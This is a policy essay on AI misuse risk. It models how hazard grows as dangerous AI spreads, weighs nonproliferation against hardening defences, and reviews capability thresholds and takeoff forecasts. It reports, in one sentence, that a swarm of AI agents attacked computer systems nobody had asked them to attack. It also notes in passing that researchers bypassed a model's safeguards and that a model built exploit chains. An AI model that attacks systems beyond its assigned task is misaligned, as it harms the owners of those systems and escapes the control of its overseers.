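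Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to keep adapting its *resilience*. A resilient society repeats a cycle of three steps. It assesses the risks that new AI systems bring, it identifies and compares possible responses, and it carries out the best ones and measures whether they work. The first step can begin before a capability has spread. DARPA and ARPA-H, two US government research agencies, paid for work on hardening infrastructure in anticipation of AI that finds software flaws. Bernardi and colleagues also want companies to release models in stages, and governments to encourage defensive uses while the best systems are still ahead of the widely available ones. (Helen Toner's term for this sort of lead time is an adaptation buffer.)

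Societies can easily adapt too slowly. They took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, in some cases causing permanent damage. Interest in resilience has still grown. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of international research priorities, devotes a chapter to it. The think tank RAND expects resilience to matter more as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily from one system to another.

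### Growth in holders against growth in defences

The same mathematics can describe both views. Let *h*<sub>0</sub> be the hazard at the start of the interval, *g* the rate at which the number of holders grows, and *d* the rate at which better defences reduce the danger from each holder. The hazard after *t* years is then

$$h(t) = h_0\,e^{(g-d)t}$$

and the chance of at least one catastrophe within *T* years is

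$$P(T) = 1-\exp\!\left(-h_0\,\frac{e^{(g-d)T}-1}{g-d}\right)$$

If *g* and *d* are equal, the hazard never changes and the chance is simply 1 − *e*<sup>−*h*<sub>0</sub>*T*</sup>.

These rates compound continuously, so *g* = 50% means that the number of holders doubles about every 17 months. Defences with *d* = 30% would by themselves cut the hazard by about a quarter each year, and with *d* = 70% they would halve it. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and *g* is 50%, the chances of a catastrophe are:

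| Rate of defence | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | No time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *d* = 30% | 8% | 27% | 93% | 100% |
| *d* = 50% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 100% |
| *d* = 70% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

When *d* is greater than *g*, most of the danger comes early and the later years add almost nothing. When *d* is smaller, each year is more dangerous than the one before. People on both sides can therefore accept the formula and disagree only about whether *d* exceeds *g*. If the number of holders doubles every year, as in an earlier example, *g* is 69%, and for *d* to exceed *g*, defences have to more than halve the danger from each holder annually. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Launch* warns against assuming that this will happen, because there is "no iron law" that defensive capabilities grow in tandem with offensive ones.

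A single round of improvements isn't enough either. The three protections in the cyberterrorism example cut the danger to one eighth, but with *g* at 50%, growth in the number of holders cancels that gain in about four years. To keep *d* high, a society has to keep repeating Bernardi's cycle, and each round has to cut the danger by as large a fraction as the last.

Neither rate is likely to stay constant. Once everyone who wants a capability has it, *g* falls to zero, and any steady improvement in defence then reduces the hazard. But defence may also reach a limit, for example because some old equipment never gets replaced, and then the remaining risk keeps accumulating. If AI makes each attacker more effective, that also lowers *d*.

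Under the formula, whether slowing down helps depends on how fast defences improve and whether the slowdown also slows the growth in holders. Suppose that at full speed the interval lasts five years, the number of holders grows at 100% a year and defences improve at 30% a year, again from a starting hazard of 1%. The chance of a catastrophe is 37%. At half speed the interval lasts ten years, and if the growth in holders also halves while defences still improve at 30%, the chance falls to 27%. If defences improve at only 10%, the same slowdown raises the chance from 63% to 74%. If the slowdown affects only the most advanced AI and the number of holders keeps growing at 100%, a catastrophe within ten years is practically certain whether defences improve at 10% or 30%.

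The last case seems a serious possibility, because people can go on copying the old models during a pause.

### The 2026 proposals to lengthen the transition

The AI Futures Project's July plan would add the most time. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a "cautious decade" for solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. The plan is meant to reduce the danger of losing control of AI, give governments time to make policy, avoid concentrated power and limit job losses.

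The plan's most important provision for misuse risk is probably that companies would be open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it to Axios. Secret weights would help keep the number of holders small. Other parts of the plan make this harder, because involving more companies and countries creates more places from which weights could leak, and open research helps others build their own models.

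In the comments on the announcement of the AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, people argued about how openly AI research should be shared. One commenter expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm that would let superhuman AI run on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on sharing such research. Another suggested that limits might at least prevent misuse by lone individuals. One of the plan's authors replied that limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims, but was open to them if the political will appeared. The plan includes efforts to slow algorithmic progress, but its protection against misuse depends heavily on keeping the weights of very capable models secret for a decade.

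In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He says that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that he was alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among AI's risks, but he wants to use the extra time for alignment work.

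Other parts of his proposal could limit how many groups hold dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) reports that he supports stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. The article presents these as ways to keep China from overtaking the United States, though a stolen model could also reach other attackers.

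In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes in November that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He adds that AI itself is likely to be among the best tools for defence. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay on a political website, Anthropic is holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.

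Anthropic's safeguards only protect against attackers who use Anthropic's models. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of how AI-enabled terrorism might happen, told Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. The software developer Simon Willison notes on his blog that Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Weaker but still dangerous models could therefore keep spreading during an extra year or two gained by slowing the frontier. In that case, the extra time would reduce the risk of misuse only if it were used to build defences.

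The length of the delay matters a great deal if defences are slow. For a five-year interval with the same starting hazard of 1%, *g* at 50% and *d* at 30%, two extra years raise the chance of a catastrophe from 8% to 14%, and ten extra years raise it to 61%. With *d* at 70%, two extra years raise the chance from 3.1% to 3.7%, and ten raise it to 4.6%. Failing to build defences would be harmful under Amodei's proposal, but it could ruin the AI Futures Project's plan unless that plan also kept the number of holders from growing.

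The measures Amodei has proposed so far would slow the transition by far less than a year. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which he estimates delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. His estimates are medians from a model, and he calls the uncertainty high. Delays of a few months add little exposure, but they also give defenders little time, since few governments could plan and build a vaccine factory in five months. Lifland thinks many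 years of slowdown are needed, mainly because he doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose measures closer to adaptation. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want governments to speed up defensive uses of AI and technologies that help societies withstand and recover from disruption, which would raise *d*. They are not sure that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks. Spreading existing AI faster could also raise *g*, though much less if people use it only through well-supervised services.

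## Limiting who holds dangerous AI or hardening targets against everyone

The hazard from widely held AI changes at the rate *g* − *d*, where *g* is the growth in the number of holders and *d* is the rate at which defences reduce the danger from each holder. Governments can try to lower *g* through *nonproliferation*, which limits who can obtain a dangerous capability, or raise *d* through *hardening*, which makes targets safer against every attacker, whatever model they have.

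Most people in this dispute want both limits on who holds dangerous AI and hardened targets. They disagree about which should get most of the money and political effort, and about how long limits can last. Limits would have to last longer in a slower takeoff.

### The case for limits

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in detail for nonproliferation. They expect superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Such threats may not deter terrorist groups and small pariah states, which are less predictable, so the remaining option is to limit what they can do.

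Hendrycks and his co-authors do not rely on defence because they think attackers have the advantage in the two areas that worry them most. A pathogen copies itself and spreads while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Power grids and water systems often run software that nobody has patched for years, sometimes because the system cannot stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Hendrycks and his co-authors would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, and would limit it if it favours attackers and the harm could be catastrophic. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they consider the question debatable.

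Suppose defences stop 99% of attempts to cause mass casualties. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. To get that below 1% by defence alone, defenders would have to stop 99.99% of attempts. With only two attempts, the original 99% defence leaves a 2% chance. Limiting the number of attempts can therefore reduce the risk to a level that better defences might never reach.

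Hendrycks and his co-authors propose limits on chips, model weights and access to finished models. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations, and that chips their owners called obsolete were out of use. New firmware could also let a chip estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and switch itself off in the wrong country. Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that fewer working chips would reach the wrong people, but they don't claim that all smuggling would stop.

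They also want AI companies to guard their model weights and research ideas much better against well-funded terrorists and insiders who believe that models should be free. They don't ask for enough security to keep out a rival superpower, because that could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. They think publishing dangerous weights may be far worse than theft by a rival state, because publication is irreversible and puts the model within reach of terrorists. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

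The remaining measures apply to models that the public can use. Developers would filter inputs and outputs, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and check customers' identities, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some protected systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. They favour mandatory government testing, and they prefer legal liability to licences because the best safeguards can change every year.

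All this would work much better if China did the same. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese scholars, argues that both countries want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. One of the scholars, Kyle Chan, proposes common rules for how models handle cyber, chemical and biological requests. Otherwise attackers could pick the least restrictive system in either country.

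### Why a fixed capability is hard to contain

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of this reasoning. She agrees that AI may soon make attacks on infrastructure or with novel pathogens much easier, that enough people would try, and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions. But she does not think strict nonproliferation is the only way to manage the risk.

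Her objection depends on a distinction between two policy aims. A *frontier target* concerns whichever systems are currently the most advanced, for instance when a government wants to know how close anyone is to artificial general intelligence. Training those systems costs more every year, so a government can concentrate on a few very large computing clusters. A *fixed-capability target* concerns a particular level of ability, such as enough to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The first model to reach that level may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability target, because the smallpox is just as deadly if the model that helped make it is three years old.

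Suppose that the first model able to guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen costs $1 billion to train, and that the cost of matching it falls tenfold every two years, roughly the rate one company claimed for GPT-3. Matching it would cost $10 million after four years and $100,000 after eight. A regulator that started by watching a handful of companies would also have to watch universities, start-ups and wealthy hobbyists. If anyone published the weights, everyone else would only have to pay for the hardware to run them.

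Toner compares this to an imagined world where a small nuclear bomb needs ever less uranium, at ever lower enrichment. At first, governments could easily track large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. She thinks AI is developing this way, though nuclear technology did not. By her account, something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

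Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that tracking chips works because computing power largely determines how capable a model is, with a correlation above 95% on standard benchmarks. That is good evidence that chip controls can slow a country trying to build the best model, but much weaker evidence that they can keep an older capability out of reach, because better methods let developers match old models with fewer chips. For a similar reason, *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes computing power as an increasingly limited guide to risk. It suggests testing models directly for dangerous abilities, but acknowledges that such tests are hard to put into practice.

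AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that no input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China despite export controls, and the few firms that dominate chip production may not dominate it forever. Export controls do give a country time before its competitors catch up, and the article sees the real policy question as how to use that time.

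This weakness is more serious in a slow takeoff. Limits on access may only have to hold for a year if takeover-capable AI arrives a year after the first AI with harmful capability, but if it arrives fifteen years later, they have to hold throughout that time while the cost of copying the capability keeps falling. Toner is most sceptical of schemes meant to last more than a couple of years. When she presses people who favour nonproliferation, she often finds that they expect very fast progress, worry at least as much about AI takeover, and want to delay open releases by only a year or two. She largely agrees with that milder version, and she still thinks chip export controls are useful for limiting who can build the largest clusters.

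### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner instead proposes making full use of what she calls an *adaptation buffer*, the limited time during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers cannot do it yet. Governments and companies would use this time to prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their security, building the newest AI capabilities into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack. For biology, she suggests measures such as stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing drugs that work against many pathogens. She says she is an expert in neither field and offers these ideas as sketches.

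She gives two ways to enlarge the buffer. One is to delay the point when everyone has the capability, using limited, targeted restrictions. She values the existing practice of keeping the most advanced models private for some time before similar open ones appear. The other is to recognise the capability earlier. If developers run trials of how much their models help people make biological weapons, defenders can start work before the help becomes substantial. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

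A long interval doesn't necessarily make these buffers long. A ten-year interval might contain a dozen dangerous capabilities, each with its own buffer of a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability (cited in Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

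Forecasting seems the more neglected of Toner's two methods. It restricts nobody, and a warning six months earlier gives defenders as much extra time as a release six months later. But people may not act on a forecast. A government that has just watched a new model break into a bank is much more likely to pay for better security than one that has only read a forecast.

### Extraordinary interventions

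In a 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should build resilience before resorting to drastic restrictions. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell.

Kapoor and Narayanan use three marks to judge how extraordinary an intervention is:

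- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that someone expects, not harm that has happened. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure could deal with the risk.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

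An intervention doesn't need all three to count, but the more it has, the stronger the case for it must be. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and chip export controls modest. Seriously enforcing nonproliferation would go much further, because it would require restricting open-weight models and giving the government authority over which models companies may release.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic said that researchers at Amazon had prompted the government's concerns by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to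 Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, after Anthropic had added safeguards.

The order affected customers who had done nothing wrong, and the executive branch issued it alone. It was a precaution, since the weakness was real but the only people known to have found it were researchers. Anthropic claimed that many openly available models had the same vulnerability. If so, the order may have achieved little, because an attacker could have switched to one of those models on the day Fable 5 went offline.

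Kapoor and Narayanan also think nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences in the meantime. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reply that they propose several layers of protection, but these can all fail together. If someone publishes the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model that runs on ordinary hardware, chip tracking and weight security no longer help, and users can strip out the safeguards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

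Kapoor and Narayanan say the gap between the best AI and what the public can use is at most a few months, partly because companies sell access to their best models. But selling access widely doesn't necessarily give many people dangerous capabilities, if the companies supervise their customers effectively. The estimate of a few months fits the cyber capabilities of open-weight models, but it may not fit every capability.

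They also worry that restrictions would keep expanding. The nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years, but other powerful digital technologies will follow AI, and each could bring demands for new controls. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* similarly argues that the greater risk at present is the harm restrictions on open models would do to innovation and liberty.

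The encryption example is a fair warning that governments can overestimate a danger. It is less useful for deciding what to do if the danger is real, since encryption could not help one person start a pandemic.

### What a few months can achieve

Even if limits gain only a few months, those months could be very valuable for securing software. Anthropic kept an earlier Mythos model from the public and gave selected partners access under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how organisations such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used this access, and suggests that a few weeks' head start might have been all they needed. In such cases a short, mild restriction can be enough.

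Limits can also spread between countries without a treaty. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so American rules alone would leave attackers many models to choose from. But in November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had recently reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their models, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship. A month earlier, China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. One analyst they quote thinks Beijing increasingly sees such capabilities as strategic assets. Limits adopted for that reason could still reduce the number of holders, at least as long as Chinese companies believe the rules will last.

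These steps leave the older models in circulation. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Nobody can recall the copies of that model people have already downloaded.

Experience in cybersecurity also offers some support for hardening targets without limiting who holds the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan point to automated tools that have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. Anyone, including criminals, could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. But before protections caught up, early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage and teenagers brought down leading shopping sites. Societies survived those failures and could learn from them, which is harder to count on with a pandemic pathogen.

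For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would intervene at the steps between a plan and an attack. An attacker has to buy materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skill, which AI may not supply. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures work against attackers whether or not they use AI. Screening DNA orders is also a form of nonproliferation, but it restricts materials instead of models. It may stay effective for longer because physical DNA, unlike a model, can't be sent over the internet.

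### Why societies may not harden in time

Hardening depends on many people doing their jobs well, often in organisations with little money. Schools, hospitals, small utilities and local governments all have to improve their own security. Kapoor and Narayanan explain why the US government has done so little to help. Congress has to pass laws and find money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to pass warnings on to thousands of organisations. Decades of accumulated procedure and veto points have made the federal government bad at this. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier, because the president can do it alone, and it feels fair, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

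Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That may be right, but it is a weakness in their case. If resilience has not been built because the legislature is slow, advising the legislature to build it does not make it faster. One possible way round this is to appeal to national competition. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country's gains from AI will depend on how much is left after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A finance ministry might pay for hospital security on those grounds even if it doubts the catastrophic scenarios.

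Neglecting resilience also makes crude restrictions more likely. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that if a government has no tests for open models and no defences ready when a dangerous one appears, security agencies will easily persuade political leaders that a crackdown is the only choice. So people who dislike restrictions on AI have a particular reason to want targets hardened early.

Toner concedes that her own approach might fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats appear within a few years, perhaps alongside economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and a risk of losing control of superintelligent systems, she doubts society would cope. The approach could also fail against a single threat if the buffer is too short or the necessary changes are too hard. Her example is a new technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer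 would be close to zero, because everyone who held those models could apply the technique immediately.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience against AI "uneven and largely untested", and describes the balance between AI-assisted attack and defence as uncertain. This makes it risky to relax limits on who holds dangerous AI in the expectation that defences will improve. It is also a reason to start hardening targets while the threats are still small enough that mistakes do little damage.

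### What a one-year delay is worth

In the earlier five-year interval with *h*<sub>0</sub> = 1%, *g* = 50% and *d* = 30%, the chance of a catastrophe was about 8.2%.

Now suppose that limits on access hold the number of holders constant for the first year, and that growth then resumes at 50%. During the year of delay, defences improve at some rate *d*<sub>1</sub>, and afterwards at the usual 30%. If the interval continues for *T* years after the delay, the total hazard is

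$$H = h_0\,\frac{1-e^{-d_1}}{d_1} + h_0\,e^{-d_1}\,\frac{e^{(g-d)T}-1}{g-d}$$

and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. The left-hand term is the hazard during the delay. (With no defensive work, it is simply *h*<sub>0</sub>.) The factor *e*<sup>−*d*₁</sup> in the other term reduces the hazard in every later year by whatever defenders achieved during the delay.

The result also depends on whether the delay postpones takeover-capable AI, whose arrival ends the interval. If governments hold back only open-weight models, the leading developers continue and takeover-capable AI still arrives after five years, but it arrives after six if governments slow the whole field.

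| Defensive work during the delay | Interval still lasts 5 years | Interval lasts 6 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (*d*<sub>1</sub> = 0) | 6.9% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary (*d*<sub>1</sub> = 30%) | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Crash programme (*d*<sub>1</sub> = 70%) | 3.7% | 4.9% |

If the whole field slows down for a year and no defensive work is done, the risk rises from 8.2% to 9.1%, because the same number of people eventually get the capability and the world lives through one more dangerous year. To keep the risk at 8.2%, defenders have to cut the danger from each holder by about 11% during the delay. A crash programme that halves that danger brings the risk down to 4.9%.

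Even a wasted delay helps somewhat if takeover-capable AI still arrives on schedule, because fewer actors will hold dangerous AI when the interval ends. This again assumes that whatever follows the interval is safer.

The same crash programme without delay would give a risk of 5.8%, which is better than delay without defensive work, whichever way the interval ends, but worse than doing both. These figures depend on rates that nobody has measured, and a lower *g* would make delay less valuable. Still, a government with the political strength for only one of the two policies should probably consider the crash programme seriously before choosing delay.

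The formula overstates the value of some short delays because it assumes that defences improve smoothly, with four months bringing about a third of a year's progress. Software patching may progress at this rate or faster. But a vaccine factory that takes three years to build protects nobody until it opens, so a four-month delay helps only if it covers the last few months before opening.

### Setting limits by how fast defences can improve

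Limits should therefore last longer where defence takes longer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that patching may take only a few weeks, while vaccines, stockpiles and disease surveillance take so long to prepare that a government that waits for a dangerous model to appear will be too late. On this view, a brief delay in releasing a strong hacking model makes sense if defenders get access first. A longer ban on publishing the weights of expert-level virology models also seems easier to justify than a general ban on open weights, though it becomes more burdensome each year as more developers become able to train such a model.

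The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) turns this into a test for releasing a model. It weighs the model's capabilities, who might misuse it and in what setting against society's resilience, which determines how much risk society can safely absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release in 2027 could therefore be acceptable in 2030 if defences had improved enough. Open release also helps defenders by giving them tools they can run and adapt themselves, but this lowers the total risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers gain access.

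A test like this sets a condition for lifting a limit, which partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan's question about where restrictions would stop. It also puts pressure on governments to build the defences, since slow work would keep useful models from the public for longer.

Before allowing the release of an open-weight model, a regulator would have to judge whether hospitals and power companies could withstand an attack that has never happened. That would be hard, and if the regulator was wrong, nobody could withdraw the model. Developers in other countries may not wait for the regulator either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present stage of open-weight AI as a short period when societies can still prepare while the threats are comparatively limited, and argues that preparation should reinforce controls on AI, not replace them. A government can begin preparing without first deciding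 whether a particular model is safe to release.

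## How long the interval lasts according to takeoff models

The interval between the first AI with harmful capability and the first takeover-capable AI is both the time people have to prepare for misuse and the time in which the danger can build up. It has probably already begun, so its length depends mainly on when takeover-capable AI arrives and only partly on the speed of takeoff. If a six-month takeoff ended in mid-2035, the interval for biological misuse would still have lasted about ten years.

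### When the interval began

The best evidence on when the interval starts comes from AI companies' tests of their own models against danger thresholds. OpenAI has two main levels, High and Critical. In July 2025 it decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks online for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. A model is High in this domain if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that no earlier OpenAI product had reached that level, and that the level covers known biological and chemical threats, not new ones.

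OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice that much, and that it applied the level as a precaution. OpenAI gave the same explanation when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, again as a precaution. Its framework uses that level for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

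OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

The evidence here was much firmer than in July 2025. In expert-run tests, Astra attacked a hardened web browser and built a series of exploits that took control of the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

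Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and it found that its models had reached the lower one. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher one, which concerns novel weapons, although without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

OpenAI's High level in biology fits the definition of harmful capability, if the precaution was warranted. Its High level in cyber fits less well, because automated attacks on moderately defended targets mostly do limited damage. The Critical level seems to fit better there. July 2025 is therefore a reasonable start date for the interval in biology, and September 2026 in cyber.

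Either date could be wrong. A precautionary label may come before the real capability. If novices got substantial help only from mid-2026 onwards, the biological interval is a year shorter. The labels could also be late, since a company tests only its own models and decides for itself what counts as meaningful help. A label describes what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, so on the first day the developer might be the only one with the capability. How soon others have it too depends on how quickly capabilities pass from closed models to open ones.

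### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

The date of takeover-capable AI has to come from forecasts. The most explicit of the older models is by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. His *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year.

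The main quantity in the model is effective compute, which measures how much computing power goes into training a model and how well the training methods use it:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software quality} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. Takeoff lasts roughly as long as developers take to increase effective compute by that factor.

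In a simple version of the model, human researchers do all the work and effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude each year. The 10,000-fold gap is four orders of magnitude, so crossing it takes eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully raises this to about twelve. Davidson then lets AI do a growing share of the research on software and chips, which speeds up progress and cuts the estimate to about five years.

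He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. The median takeoff fell to 2.9 years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. After allowing for things the model leaves out, he puts the median at three years but gives a 10% chance that takeoff lasts more than twenty.

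Takeoff could be long mainly because AI may be far better at some tasks than at others. It could master the first fifth of tasks, where training data are plentiful and answers are easy to check, long before it could do the rest. But Davidson finds it hard to make the model produce a takeoff of more than ten years without assuming that full automation is extremely difficult.

His model also implies that, if the difficulty of full automation stays fixed, making takeoff two years longer brings full automation forward by about three years, because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up research. The 20% milestone then comes about five years earlier. A slower takeoff could therefore make the period of misuse risk start earlier as well as last longer.

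Davidson's original forecast, with a median of 2043 for full automation, is out of date. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and that his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data. This faster progress should also shorten the takeoff, since developers cross the same gap in less time.

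### A software intelligence explosion

Chips take years to design and manufacture in quantity, but a developer can use a better algorithm almost at once. A *software intelligence explosion* is a run of rapid progress in which AI improves AI software without more computing power. Whether it happens depends on how much more research better AI can do and how much harder each further improvement is to find.

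One way to describe the outcome is to suppose that every doubling of research speed takes *b* times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes *t*<sub>1</sub>, then *n* doublings take

$$t_1\,\frac{1-b^{\,n}}{1-b}$$

If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes *b* times as long as the one before, ten doublings take less than ten months with *b* = 0.7 and about six and a half years with *b* = 1.2. A modest difference in assumptions about diminishing returns is therefore enough to change the forecast from a fast takeoff to a slow one.

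Davidson and Houlden modelled this process for Forethought in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated the strength of the feedback mainly from how much more efficient AI systems have become at reaching the same performance. Their model holds computing power fixed, which isolates the effect of software progress but leaves out new chips that would arrive during a longer takeoff.

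*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, also holds computing power fixed. It assumes that by March 2027 AI can do the work of the best human coder, faster and cheaply. It estimates how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone, and then how much AI would speed up that work.

| Milestone | Median date | Years to next milestone with humans only | Speed-up from AI |
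| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 (15% chance of 0) | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence at all cognitive tasks | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

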